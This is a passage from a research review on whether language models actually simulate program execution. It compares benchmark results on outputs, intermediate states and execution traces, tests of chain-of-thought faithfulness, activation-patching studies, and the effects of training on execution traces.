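REval also combines the four answers into a consistency score. Chen, Li and colleagues argue that each question requires the knowledge needed for the one before it, so a model shouldn't get a later question right after failing an earlier one. A model earns 1 point if all four answers are right, ½ if only the output is wrong, ¼ if only the first two are right and ⅛ if only the first is right. Every other combination earns nothing. The average over all items, multiplied by 100, was 42.5 for GPT-4-Turbo, 20.6 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 10.3 across all 15 models.

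These very low scores depend heavily on accuracy. If GPT-4-Turbo's four answers were right or wrong independently of each other, it would get all four right on 0.884 × 0.714 × 0.577 × 0.826 ≈ 30% of items, and partial credit would bring its score to about 35. The same calculation gives about 15 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 3.9 for the base version of CodeLlama 7B, which actually scored 4.0.

GPT-4-Turbo's answers are somewhat more consistent with each other than independent answers would be, while CodeLlama's are hardly more consistent. GPT-4-Turbo's extra 8 points don't have to come from using one simulation of the run to answer all four questions. Some programs are easier than others, and a model will tend to get all four questions right on an easy program even if it answers each in a different way.

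The assumed order of the questions is also doubtful. In the prime-factor program, one can know that the loop continues without knowing the value of `largest`. A model that gets the value wrong and the next line right scores zero, even though its two answers don't contradict each other.

### Better outputs without better paths

Later models do much better on REval, though not equally on all four questions. Tang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *CodeReasoner*, trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder on predicting outputs and inputs. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepCodeReasoner*, started from the same model and also trained it on intermediate values. These are the percentages of correct answers they report:

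| Model | Line runs? | Variable | Next line | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5 | 72.4 | 64.7 | 84.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 85.6 | 66.7 | 68.7 | 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 78.6 | 51.7 | 49.7 | 60.3 |
| CodeReasoner 7B | 86.4 | 67.2 | 51.4 | 84.3 |
| StepCodeReasoner 7B | 94.4 | 82.3 | 63.1 | 91.8 |

CodeReasoner's training raised the 7B model's output score by 24 percentage points but its next-line score by less than 2. The trained 7B model predicted outputs about as well as the 32B model but scored 17 points lower on next lines. The 14B version gained 9 points on outputs and none on next lines.

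CodeReasoner's accuracy on variables rose by 15 points, but it did not get better at naming the next line. If it had simply become better at following programs line by line, it should have improved at both. It may have learned to track values without learning to answer questions about position in the code. The next-line question was also unlike anything in its training.

Other results suggest that the form of a question can greatly affect a model's score. When Tang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B the same training, its output score rose from 38% to 46%, but its score on variables fell from 39% to 13%. REval counts an answer as correct only if both the value and the type are right, so the model more likely stopped answering in the required form than forgot how variables change while improving at outputs.

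SemCoder, a small code model, got 56% of the outputs right but gave no usable answers to the questions about variables and next lines. Tang and colleagues think it didn't understand the prompts.

### Listing every line

In *CoCoNUT*, Beger and Dutta (2025) asked models to list, in order, every line number a program executes. Most of their programs are HumanEval solutions. One of them finds the shortest palindrome that begins with a given text. It removes letters one at a time from the front until what remains is a palindrome, then adds the removed letters in reverse order to the end of the original text.

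For 'xyz' the program returns 'xyzyx', and the correct execution path is lines 22, 25, 27, 6, 28, 27, 6, 28, 27, 6, 30. Line 27 is the loop condition, and line 6 is the palindrome check it calls. A model can work out 'xyzyx' from the description, but to give the path it has to determine that the program makes the check three times.

Gemini 1.5 Pro did best, listing every path correctly for 47% of the HumanEval tasks, which have about seven runs each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so for 41% and GPT-4o for 21%. The strongest models' accuracy dropped sharply on paths longer than about 25 lines, and almost no model succeeded on paths longer than 40 lines. On a separate set of programs that use recursion, no model got more than 3% of the paths right.

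Chain of thought raised Gemini's score only from 47.0% to 47.2%. One reason may be that a list of executed lines is already a kind of written trace, although it omits the variables' values.

Some of the failures come from not following instructions. GPT-4o often listed the line with the function's name or lines from the function's description, although the prompt excluded them. A model that traced the palindrome program perfectly but added one such line would get no credit under exact-match scoring.

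Beger and Dutta compared how well models trace a program's execution path with how well they write code. For Llama 3.1 70B, they found practically no correlation between the tasks on which it wrote faulty code and those on which it traced the path badly. Their results show that models that write good programs often can't list the path execution takes through one. They didn't compare tracing with output prediction, so their results don't show how often a model predicts the right output but lists the wrong path.

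### GPT-5's missing states

*CoRE* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares how well more recent models predict outputs and intermediate states. It uses 60 programming problems, each with several working solutions, and 243 questions about difficult steps, which language models wrote and human experts checked. A model gets credit for a problem's output only if it predicts every output correctly for every solution. The score for intermediate states is the share of these questions the model answers correctly, averaged over problems.

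| Model | Outputs, direct prompt (%) | States, direct prompt (%) | States, chain of thought (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.6 | 19.0 | 64.9 |
| o3 | 83.5 | 9.7 | 67.6 |
| Claude 4.5 | 65.9 | 62.4 | 64.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.0 | 68.0 | 64.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 41.8 | 27.7 | 64.7 |
| Claude 3.7 | 12.1 | 61.9 | 63.0 |
| Qwen 3 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 18.9 |

Gao and colleagues use the term "superficial execution" for getting the output right but the intermediate states wrong, and conclude that models rely on heuristics. GPT-5's scores of 85% on outputs and 19% on states seem to be a striking example. The state questions target steps where errors are likely, but this alone can't explain the gap, because a model that simulates the run has to get through those steps too.

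But the other models' results make this reading hard to accept. Claude 3.7 predicted far fewer outputs correctly than GPT-5 but answered more than three times as many state questions correctly. GPT-5 and o3 both reason before answering by default, so telling them to reason shouldn't have given them a new ability, yet it raised o3's score on states from 10% to 68%. It seems more likely that these models misunderstood the direct prompt or answered it in a form that the scoring didn't accept.

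The scores with a chain of thought are also suspiciously similar. Seven of the eight models, including DeepSeek-R1, answered between 63% and 68% of the state questions correctly, while their output scores ranged from 34% to 88%. If the state questions measured how well models follow a program, we would expect the state scores to vary more. Perhaps about a third of the questions are ambiguous or have an expected answer that models rarely give. In one example from Gao and colleagues, the model has to give the value of `x` in the first iteration of a loop that contains `x -= 1`, but the question doesn't specify whether this is the value before or after that line.

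### Wrong values before a right answer

Wang and colleagues tested models on intermediate values by adding about three `print` statements to each CRUXEval function, after important assignments, after loops and before the function returns. The model has to predict each printed value and then the output. CodeReasoner 7B got 85.6% of the outputs right but only 63.5% of the printed values.

Some of the wrong values must have occurred in runs with a right output. Even if every value was wrong in the runs with a wrong output, those runs would account for only 14.4 of the 36.5 percentage points of wrong values. The other 22 points would come from runs with a right output, so about a quarter of the values in those runs would be wrong. This assumes that runs in both groups have similar numbers of values. For StepCodeReasoner, whose training rewarded correct values, the same calculation gives at least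 12%.

Wang and colleagues describe this as "right answer, wrong logic". That plausibly explains part of the gap, but some of the errors may be harmless, like the two that cancel out in the sum of Listing 2's items. Format probably matters too, because StepCodeReasoner had been trained to predict printed lines and CodeReasoner had not.

### Computing a state only when asked

A model may also fail to report a state because it stops at the wrong iteration, a mistake that needn't affect its output prediction. This may partly explain why the models that Chen, Bucur and colleagues tested did worse on states than on the outputs of the same runs.

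A correct answer about an intermediate state shows that the model can find the state, but not that it used the state to predict the output. REval puts each question in a separate prompt, so the model can't look back at how it predicted the output and works out the state from the program again. Someone who predicts the output by knowing that the largest prime factor of 15 is 5 can still trace the loop when asked about it. The model may not have traced the run even to find the state, since a formula can also give the values in the middle of a loop, as in `abc310_e`.

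Asking a model for the intermediate state right after it predicts the output, in the same conversation, doesn't solve this. In Listing 2, the first seven items of the output are the list after two iterations, so a model could copy them.

Wrong answers can be more informative. Suppose Listing 2 returns the sum of its items, and a model reports that the list after two iterations is [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 9], when the last item should be 3. Continuing the program from this list gives a sum of 40 instead of 34. If the model also predicts 40, it has made the same mistake in both answers, so it probably used the same method for both. If it predicts 34, the output probably didn't come from the list it reported, unless a second error canceled the first.

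The model that answers 40 would score zero on REval if it also named the next line correctly, even though its answers are consistent with each other. Comparing each output with the one that follows from the reported state would distinguish the two cases. Even a match would not show whether the model computed the list while predicting the output. Researchers can test that only by examining and changing the model's activations.

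## What a written execution trace does and does not show

When a model writes out a run before it answers, anyone can compare the written states with what the interpreter produces. If they are all correct, it is tempting to say that the model simulates execution, but that could mean three different things:

- The model can carry out single steps of the program, such as appending one item to a list.
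- The written steps produced this answer.
- The model would go through the same steps without writing them.

A correct trace is strong evidence that the model can carry out the individual steps, because few other methods would produce one correct state after another. It doesn't show that the model got its answer from the trace, since the model could also have worked out the output directly from the code and the input. It is also no evidence about what the model does when it answers without a trace, because it would then have to keep track of the program's state internally to simulate execution, instead of writing each state down.

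### How writing gets around the number of layers

A transformer that writes out an execution trace is not limited to one pass through its layers, because it makes a new pass for each token and can use the tokens it has already written.

If a model traces `abc310_e`, the contest program with the 1,002-character input, by writing `cnt0`, `cnt1` and `ans` after each character, it needs only the next character and the previous line's three numbers to write each new line. Each line takes a few additions, however long the run is. The longer input therefore takes 1,002 lines, but computing each line takes hardly more layers than it does for the input 00110.

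*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that what a transformer gains from writing intermediate tokens depends on how the number of tokens grows with the length of the input. If it grows only logarithmically, the transformer gains little. If it grows in proportion to the input, the transformer can follow any finite-state process, including the five-ball shuffle that is probably out of reach in one pass. With any polynomial number of tokens, it can solve exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. In the proofs, the transformer imitates a simple computer one step at a time. The last two results assume a slightly modified version of the usual architecture.

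*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), by Zhiyuan Li and colleagues, reaches a similar result using circuits. With *T* written tokens, a transformer of fixed depth can compute anything that a circuit of *T* logic gates can, roughly by writing each gate's value in turn. The researchers also trained transformers on serial tasks, such as combining a series of reshuffles, and found that writing out the steps helped most when the network had few layers.

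These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. They also describe a network that never makes a mistake, while a real model can miscopy a list on any line of its trace. Even a model that could solve a problem by writing out every step may get the answer another way, while still writing the steps.

### Gains and losses from writing

In *Show Your Work* (2021), Maxwell Nye and colleagues had language models write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" before answering. This greatly improved accuracy on tasks ranging from long addition to predicting what Python programs return, for which the scratchpad was an execution trace.

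On CRUXEval, Gu and colleagues found that a chain of thought raised GPT-4's accuracy at predicting outputs from 63% to 82%, but raised its accuracy at predicting inputs only from 67% to 75%. One reason may be that a model predicting an input must guess one before it has an execution to write out. Code Llama 34B also improved on both tasks, while GPT-3.5 improved only on outputs and Code Llama 13B improved on neither.

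These averages don't show how often a model answered an item correctly without a chain of thought but incorrectly with one. This happened on many items for Code Llama 13B, Code Llama 34B and GPT-3.5, and on relatively few for GPT-4. Some of these losses are probably due to chance, because a chain of thought makes a model's answers more varied. Gu and colleagues saw this in the wider gap between the probability that at least one of five answers is right and the probability that a single answer is right.

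Like CodeLlama 7B's loss on REval, the remaining losses suggest that many direct answers didn't come from tracing. If a model had worked through the program's states in its activations, doing so in writing should have been easier, because it could then refer back to each state.

Extra serial computation also doesn't help if the model gets a step wrong even in isolation. On the CRUXEval function that checks for a suffix, GPT-4 with a chain of thought consistently answered that 'uMeGndkGh' ends with 'kG'. Gu and colleagues also tried scratchpad-style prompts, and GPT-4 failed in the same way. They write that many of the failed chains of thought contain simple mistakes about things the model seems to know.

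### Comparing traces with the interpreter

*L0-Reasoning Bench* (Sun, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) tests only whether a model can write a correct trace. It uses simple Python functions generated by rule, with small input numbers, short lists, and few operations beyond addition, subtraction, equality tests, and appending and removing items. Each prompt contains a function and four inputs with their complete traces. The model must then write the trace for a new input, giving the line number and any changed value at each step. A trace counts as correct only if every line matches.

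These are the percentages of correct traces for some of the models, which date from 2024 and early 2025. The column headings give the average number of steps in each of four groups of 500 items.

| Model | Reasoning | 13 steps | 80 steps | 164 steps | 246 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | on | 98.6 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 87.8 |
| o1 | on | 96.6 | 97.4 | 91.4 | 82.6 |
| QwQ-32B | on | 95.3 | 84.7 | 84.5 | 82.0 |
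| o3-mini | on | 98.8 | 67.2 | 46.2 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | off | 85.8 | 76.4 | 74.2 | 69.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | off | 77.2 | 61.7 | 59.2 | 54.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | off | 20.8 | 9.6 | 8.6 | 6.3 |

On the longest traces, Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually wrote about 246 lines without an error, so it must be able to carry out these steps very reliably.

As on contest programs, accuracy falls much more slowly than a constant error rate per step would predict. At the rate implied by its 13-step traces, GPT-4o would get about 6% of the 246-step traces right, but it gets 69%. The programs have at most 50 lines, so long traces repeat the same lines, and a model that has understood the loop may rarely make a mistake. Some errors also occur about once per trace instead of once per step. GPT-4o and o3-mini often leave out the last check of a loop's condition, which makes the whole trace wrong under the strict scoring.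 o3-mini's 30% may therefore reflect omitted lines more than a failure to keep track of the variables.

How well a model carries out a single step depends on the operation. Sun and colleagues tested operations separately and counted the correct steps before a model's first error. On addition and subtraction, Qwen2.5 32B averaged 5.3 steps, the full length of the traces. When it had to read items from lists of 50 to 55 numbers, it averaged 0.7 out of 5.3, and GPT-4o averaged 3.2. A correct trace of a program with short lists is therefore poor evidence that the model could trace the same program with long ones.

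A model can also sometimes write a correct trace without following the code. Sun and colleagues removed the program from the prompt and left only the example traces, and Qwen2.5 32B still got some traces right, so it must have inferred the pattern from the examples. When the examples came from other programs, both Qwen2.5 32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse. The scores in the table therefore measure how well a model traces a program after four demonstrations of that program, which is easier than CRUXEval's task.

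Reasoning before the trace also mattered. QwQ-32B wrote 86.6% of all traces correctly with its usual reasoning and 23.3% when the researchers made it start the trace immediately. Writing the steps can't explain the difference, because the model does that in both cases. Sun and colleagues credit step-by-step reasoning and self-correction. But part of the loss probably comes from the unfamiliar situation of being forced to skip its reasoning, since the ordinary Qwen2.5 32B, which never reasons first, scored 50.4%.

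### Where reasoning goes wrong

*Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia et al., 2025) examines the reasoning of four models that think before answering: DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet. The study used 427 programs from LiveCodeBench and an extended version of HumanEval, with twelve inputs for each program. Some inputs were ordinary, some were extreme (such as an empty or very long string), and some were invalid and made the program crash. Accuracy ranged from 85% to 98% across the three types of input.

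For the wrong answers, the researchers looked for the statement at which the reasoning first departed from the real run. They sorted the errors into nine types:

- mistakes in computation
- mistakes in indexing
- mistakes in control flow, such as taking the wrong branch
- skipped statements
- misread input
- mistakes about what a built-in method does
- invented content
- a failure to verify or follow the logic
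- a final output that the model misreports

Claude 4 Sonnet otherwise traces code well, but in one example it was wrong about what Python's `split()` returns while tracing a program that reads groups of brackets. GPT-4 made the same kind of error on CRUXEval.

If a model traces a run correctly but then misreports the output, the trace did not determine the answer, at least on that item. But when Abdollahi and colleagues gave the models reliable intermediate results from a tool, 58% of the mistakes in computation disappeared. In many of these cases, then, a wrong value in the trace probably did lead to the wrong answer, though a second attempt might have fixed some of them anyway.

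The study examined only failures, so it doesn't measure how often a right output follows a wrong trace. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's experts found that this was common in some small models and very rare in the strongest ones. Even a flawless trace doesn't show whether the model used it. To find out, an experimenter has to change the trace and see whether the answer changes too.

### Changing the trace

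*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), by Tamera Lanham and colleagues, tested whether a model's answer depends on the reasoning it writes. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or reworded it, and then asked for the answer. If the answer stayed the same after they removed most of the reasoning, the model probably didn't need that reasoning. The results varied greatly from task to task, and on most tasks larger models depended less on what they had written.

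These early tests used multiple-choice questions with free-form reasoning, where it is often unclear what answer should follow from the edited reasoning. With an execution trace, it is clear what should follow from an edit. Suppose a model has traced Listing 2, the list-copying loop, through the third round, where the list is [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 6], and an experimenter changes the last item to 9. The fourth round appends a copy of the last item. A model that continues from the edited trace will answer [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 9, 9], and one that goes back to the code and the original input will answer [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 6, 6].

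Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, ran this kind of test on 788 CRUXEval items with twelve open models. Each model wrote a trace and then an output. If the trace was correct, the researchers changed a value in it. If it was wrong, they replaced it with a correct one. Then they asked for the output again. Here are the results for half of the models:

| Model | Output fits own trace | Output fits edited trace | Fits edited trace, among items that fitted before |
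|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 74% | 17% | 22% |
| Qwen3 32B | 66% | 27% | 36% |
| Qwen3 8B | 55% | 35% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60% | 47% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 29% | 69% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 46% | 34% | 63% |

The last column divides the share of items where the answer matched the trace both before and after the edit by the share where it matched before the edit. This partly corrects for a model's general difficulty in working out what a trace implies. Qwen3 235B's answers match its own traces more often than any other model's, but they match the edited trace in only about a fifth of those cases. A match with its own trace is therefore weak evidence that the trace produced the answer. Llama 3.1 70B's answers usually match the edited trace too, so they seem to depend much more on what the trace contains.

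Somov and colleagues suggest that the stronger Qwen models compute the output from the function and input rather than from the trace. This would explain why, among the larger Qwen models, those better at code follow edits less. But the edit makes the trace conflict with the code, so ignoring the edit can be sensible. A programmer who finds a 9 in her notes that the program could not have produced will correct it, even if she had been relying on her notes until then. The test shows that Qwen3 235B can often do without the trace, but not that the trace played no part when it was correct.

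The researchers tried to remove the conflict by telling the model to treat the trace as the ultimate truth, even when it contradicted the rest of the prompt. Qwen3 8B was no more consistent across both tests than before (30%), and Llama 3.1 8B improved only from 22% to 25%. They don't report this variant for Qwen3 235B, where it would matter most. Training the two 8B models to prefer answers that follow the edit helped more, raising Qwen to 37% and Llama to 34%.

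In another variant, the model passed the trace to a tool that worked out the output, and nearly all the inconsistency disappeared. Somov and colleagues take this as confirmation that the Qwen models had been bypassing the trace, and weren't simply unable to work out what it implied. However, the tool removes both possible causes of the failures. The model only has to copy the trace it was given, so it doesn't have to compute anything from the trace and has no opportunity to compute the output from the code. We therefore can't tell from its success which of the two had caused the failures.

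All the Qwen models ran with reasoning mode off, so the results apply to short traces that a model writes on request. A model that reasons for thousands of tokens may depend more on the text it writes.

### Which answers to count

Researchers who test whether reasoning produces answers sometimes look only at items the model got right. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, show how this can raise the score. They edited arithmetic tasks and recorded whether the model changed its answer as it should. The statistical point also applies to tests that edit the model's reasoning instead.

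Let *C* be 1 if the model's original answer is right and 0 otherwise, and let *A* be 1 if it responds correctly to the edit. The score on right answers exceeds the score on all answers by

E[*AC*]/E[*C*] − E[*A*] = Cov(*A*, *C*)/P(*C* = 1).

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 tasks right, and responds correctly to the edit on 60 of those 80 but only 5 of the other 20. It then responds correctly to the edit on 75% of the tasks it got right and 65% of all tasks. These two rates would be equal only if getting a task right were uncorrelated with responding correctly to the edit.

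For GLM-5.3, Pan and Pan measured a gap of 7.4 percentage points over 1,000 tasks. Task difficulty probably causes some of it, because a model is more likely to fail both the original and edited versions of a harder task. Differences in the number of operations account for about 43% of the gap, and the cause of the rest is unknown.

Looking only at correct outputs is the right choice if the question is what a *correct* output shows, but it would be a mistake to apply the result to everything the model writes. Somov and colleagues found that models followed edits that spoiled a correct trace more often than edits that repaired a wrong one, and they describe models as easier to disrupt than to correct. Selection may also explain this difference, because a model writes wrong traces mainly on programs it finds difficult, and on those it may also have more trouble working out what the repaired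 trace implies.

### What the same models can do without writing

The simplest way to find out whether a model could go through the steps silently is to stop it from writing. The models that Chen, Bucur and colleagues tested on contest programs then lost 33 to 55 percentage points. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, include a task that makes the difference even clearer. Like the five-ball shuffle, it describes a series of swaps and asks where something ends up. These are the percentages of right answers for two small open models:

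| Objects | Guessing | Llama 3.1 8B, direct | Llama 3.1 8B, chain of thought | Qwen2.5 7B, direct | Qwen2.5 7B, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33 | 33 | 63 | 27 | 82 |
| 5 | 20 | 16 | 58 | 19 | 84 |
| 7 | 14 | 16 | 45 | 13 | 74 |

Both models do no better than chance when they answer directly. Qwen2.5 7B can evidently carry out the swaps, because it gets most answers right when it writes the swaps down. But it doesn't track the objects internally, and we couldn't learn that from its written answers alone. Larger models may carry out some swaps without writing them down, but we couldn't tell how many from their written traces.

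But a model may still have the necessary information when its direct answer is wrong. Researchers have looked for this information with activation patching, which replaces a hidden state in one run with one from another. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) applied this method to the same two models in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, using GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. They first let a model reason in writing and saved its hidden states. Then they asked the same question, told the model to give only the answer, and replaced the hidden state of the prompt's last token with one from the written reasoning.

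Llama 3.1 8B answered 8.7% of the questions correctly without a chain of thought and 84.6% with one. For 99.5% of the questions, at least one patch led to the right answer, including most of those where the written reasoning had gone wrong.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers tried every token of the reasoning at about half of the layers. That is nearly 3,000 patches per question for a typical chain of thought, and a question counts as a success if any one of them works. Some successes also depended little on the patch's content. When the researchers replaced successful patches with random vectors of the same size, about a fifth still led to the right answer.

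Many successful patches made Llama write out its steps, even though it was instructed not to show any. It was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote out full reasoning, but only 10.8% of the time when it gave just a final answer, which is hardly more than without a patch. Patching in hidden states from the first quarter of the reasoning worked best, before the model had written most of the intermediate results. The simplest explanation is that these patches often got the model to start working through the problem in writing, so they are weak evidence that it had already solved the problem silently.

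Some hidden states did carry results. When the researchers allowed fewer than 25 tokens after the patch, states from the last quarter of the reasoning did best. But by then the model had written down most of its calculations, so the results in these states could have come from the text.

In their follow-up, Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged, for each question, the hidden states whose patches had led to the right answer and subtracted half the average of those whose patches had failed. They then turned the last hidden state of the direct prompt to point in the resulting direction. Across 25 tasks, Llama's accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, and Qwen's from 52% to 86%. Both scores are higher than with a chain of thought (69% and 77%), and the models wrote an average of only 19 tokens per question.

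Mehrafarin and Konstas conclude that writing a full chain of thought is not the shortest route to the right answer, but they needed the right answers to find their directions. Each direction is the average of the patches that led the model to answer correctly. Many of the 25 tasks are multiple-choice, so if the right option is C, the direction may simply push the model towards outputting C. That would explain why the directions beat the chains of thought they came from, why averaging them over a whole task brings no gain, and why a model trained to predict the direction from the question alone didn't help.

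On the arithmetic tasks, the directions must do more than this, because the model often wrote a short calculation. On GSM8K, Llama still wrote the steps down, but used 39 tokens on average, compared with 179 in its usual chain of thought. Neither patching study used programs, and neither shows a model carrying out internally the steps it would otherwise have written.

### Reasoning that outsiders cannot read

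Outsiders can't apply these tests to many of the strongest models because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic often provide only a summary of a model's reasoning. Open models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B output their reasoning in full. A summary can leave out a wrong value that the model later corrected, or a second attempt at the loop. It might describe a trace of `abc310_e` as going through the string when the model had used the formula *k*(*k* + 1).

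Without the full text of a trace, researchers can't compare each step with the interpreter's execution, find the first error, or change a value and let the model continue. Somov and colleagues used open models partly because their test requires full control over the reasoning, which most closed models don't allow. Patching also requires access to the model's hidden states.

Researchers can check a trace that a closed model includes in its answer, but the trace doesn't replace the model's hidden reasoning. o1 wrote 83% of the longest traces in Sun and colleagues' benchmark correctly, but only after reasoning that OpenAI doesn't show. The visible trace would look the same whether the model worked through the program line by line and copied out the result, or made several attempts and wrote a clean version of the last one.

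## What models learn when trained on execution traces

Researchers can also compare training a model further on execution traces with training it on only inputs and outputs. If the model already works out a program's intermediate states when it predicts an output, the traces should help little more. If they help far more, the model probably wasn't computing those states well before. But a model trained on traces usually also writes a trace when it is tested, and writing one helps even models without special training. A large gain may therefore come from better simulation in writing and be weak evidence of what the model computes silently.

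### Training on inputs and outputs alone

Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Code Llama 34B on nearly 140,000 examples without intermediate states, and its accuracy on CRUXEval levelled off below 70%. They generated the examples the same way as the benchmark's items but didn't filter them, except to remove those whose function, input and output all matched a test item exactly.

This test favored the model, because it had seen what many of the benchmark's functions return on other inputs and could have learned a separate cue for each function. It predicted both outputs and inputs about as well as GPT-4 did when answering directly, but still failed on more than 30% of the items. Gu and colleagues suggested that training on the program state after each step might work better.

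### Meta's Code World Model

Meta has since trained on such states at a much larger scale. Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025), in *CWM*, describes Code World Model, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Each trace in its training data follows the source code and alternates between the local variables and the line that Python executes next. Variables that haven't changed are left out. For Listing 2, the list-copying loop, a trace would begin roughly like this:

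| Variables that changed | Next line |
|---|---|
| `nums` = [2, 6, 1, 3, 1] | `count = len(nums)` |
| `count` = 5 | `for i in range(-count+1, 0):` |
| `i` = −4 | `nums.append(nums[i])` |
| `nums` = [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6] | `for i in range(-count+1, 0):` |
| `i` = −3 | `nums.append(nums[i])` |

The model first trained on 8 trillion tokens of ordinary text and code. It then trained on another 5 trillion, 30% of them execution traces and records of software agents at work. The traces came from more than 120 million functions, along with contest solutions and unit tests from real projects.

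To measure the effect of the traces, the team trained smaller models, with 8 billion parameters, on different mixtures of data. Two of these mixtures differed only in whether they included traces:

| Test | Without traces | With traces |
|---|---|---|
| CRUXEval, outputs | 44.6% | 73.9% |
| CRUXEval, inputs | 45.8% | 51.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 18.6% | 18.4% |

The 29-point gain on outputs is large, but it doesn't isolate the effect of intermediate states. A trace includes the function's input and output, so training on traces also gave the model many more input-output pairs. The models may also have written out some steps before answering. The full 32B model scores 83.4% on CRUXEval outputs in a test that the team describes as "without any reasoning", but only 66.6% when it has to answer directly, so the first test probably allowed a short chain of thought. If the 8B models took the same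 kind of test, part of their gain came from writing out steps.

Training on execution traces made no difference to the model's performance on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that a model has to fix. This may be because the model can run the code while it works on a repair and doesn't have to predict the result. Chen, Bucur and colleagues cite this ablation as a reason to measure execution prediction separately from performance on whole software tasks.

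The 32B model's accuracy on CRUXEval outputs depends heavily on how it answers:

| How Code World Model answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Jumps straight to the return value, in the trace format | 58.1% |
| Answers an ordinary prompt directly | 66.6% |
| Writes the full trace | 87.7% |
| Reasons freely in words | 94.3% |

When the model writes traces, about 97% of its states are exactly right. It can therefore carry out single steps very reliably, but it gets a third of the outputs wrong when it can't write the steps down. Its direct answers are no more accurate than those of Gu and colleagues' model, which had never trained on states but had seen many of the benchmark's functions.

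### One state or a growing history

Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) make a cleaner comparison in *What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand*. They fine-tuned several versions of Llama 3.1 8B on about 300,000 Python functions, with an average of six inputs each. One version learned to predict only the output, and the others learned different kinds of traces.

In the simplest kind of trace, the model writes all the local variables after every line. A compact version lists only those that changed. Both produce a growing history that the model can refer back to. With a dynamic scratchpad, the model gets only the code, the original call and the current state, which it replaces with the next one, so it has no access to earlier states.

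A single state has to contain everything needed to continue execution. In a loop over the letters 'a', 'b', 'a', the current letter 'a' could be the first or the last, so the researchers added a count of the iterations to the state.

They also trained models on bytecode, the low-level instructions that the Python interpreter runs. For example, `return text.find(",")` is one line but five instructions: load the text, load the method, load the comma, call the method and return the result.

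| Training | CRUXEval outputs | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 1 |
| Outputs only | 49.3% | 1 |
| Full history of states | 78.7% | 10.8 lines |
| Compact history | 79.7% | 11.8 lines |
| One state, rewritten after each line | 73.3% | 8.3 lines |
| One state, rewritten after each instruction | 73.5% | 38.8 instructions |

Training on states again beat training on outputs alone by about 30 points, this time with the same starting model and the same collection of functions. But the models trained on states also wrote them out during the test, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the training and how much from writing out the states.

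The single-state models do slightly worse than those with a history, mainly because of string indexing. Without the previous steps to show which character it read last, a single-state model has to count through the string again each time. Bytecode doesn't solve this, because it looks up a character in a single instruction.

On long runs, however, the single state works better. One test function counts to *n* with four True/False digits and starts again after 15. For *n* = 3,038, the single-state model made 14,055 correct predictions in a row, while neither model with a history got beyond *n* = 103. Those 14,055 predictions are repetitive, though, since the digits go through the same 16 settings about 190 times. A model could also get the answer without the run by taking the remainder of *n* divided by 16. The model trained on outputs alone evidently hadn't learned to do this, because it got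 only one of nine inputs right.

### Learning to write from outputs alone

A model may not need to be trained on program states if it can write before it answers. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (Maimon, Yoran and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to turn real traces into step-by-step explanations in ordinary English, discarded explanations that ended in the wrong output, and fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the rest. Compared with the same training without the explanations, accuracy on CRUXEval output prediction rose from 37.5% to 68.0% for the 3B model and from 48.5% to 75.5% for the 7B model.

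The models then went through reinforcement learning, in which they reasoned about contest programs in writing and were rewarded only for predicting the right output. Afterward, the 7B model predicted 79.7% of contest outputs correctly if it had trained on the explanations and 75.7% if it hadn't. For the 3B model, the scores were 66.4% and 57.1%.

The 7B model without the explanations came within 4 points, even though neither stage of its training included a program's intermediate states. It had trained on general examples of reasoning about code and mathematics. This suggests that the plateau Gu and colleagues found may have come more from requiring their model to answer directly than from the lack of intermediate states in its training data.

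Simulation can also help a model choose among its own solutions. Maimon and colleagues had models write several solutions to a contest problem, predict what each would output on the public tests, and submit the one they expected to pass the most tests. This raised the share of correct solutions by up to 5.5 percentage points. SWE-bench scores may have stayed flat partly because that test didn't require the model to use its predictions this way.

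### What remains when the model can't write

If training on traces taught models to compute program states without writing them out, it should also improve their direct answers. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues tested this in a side experiment. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary coding examples and replaced a tenth of the data with traces or input-output pairs. Without either, the model got 36.4% of CRUXEval outputs right. It got 41.8% with input-output pairs and 38.8% with the best kinds of traces.

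These models apparently answered directly, since models that write compact traces score almost 80%. The differences are small for a benchmark of 800 items, but there is no sign that training on traces improves direct answers more than training on outputs does. Learning to write down program states seems to do little, if anything, to teach a model to compute them without writing them down.

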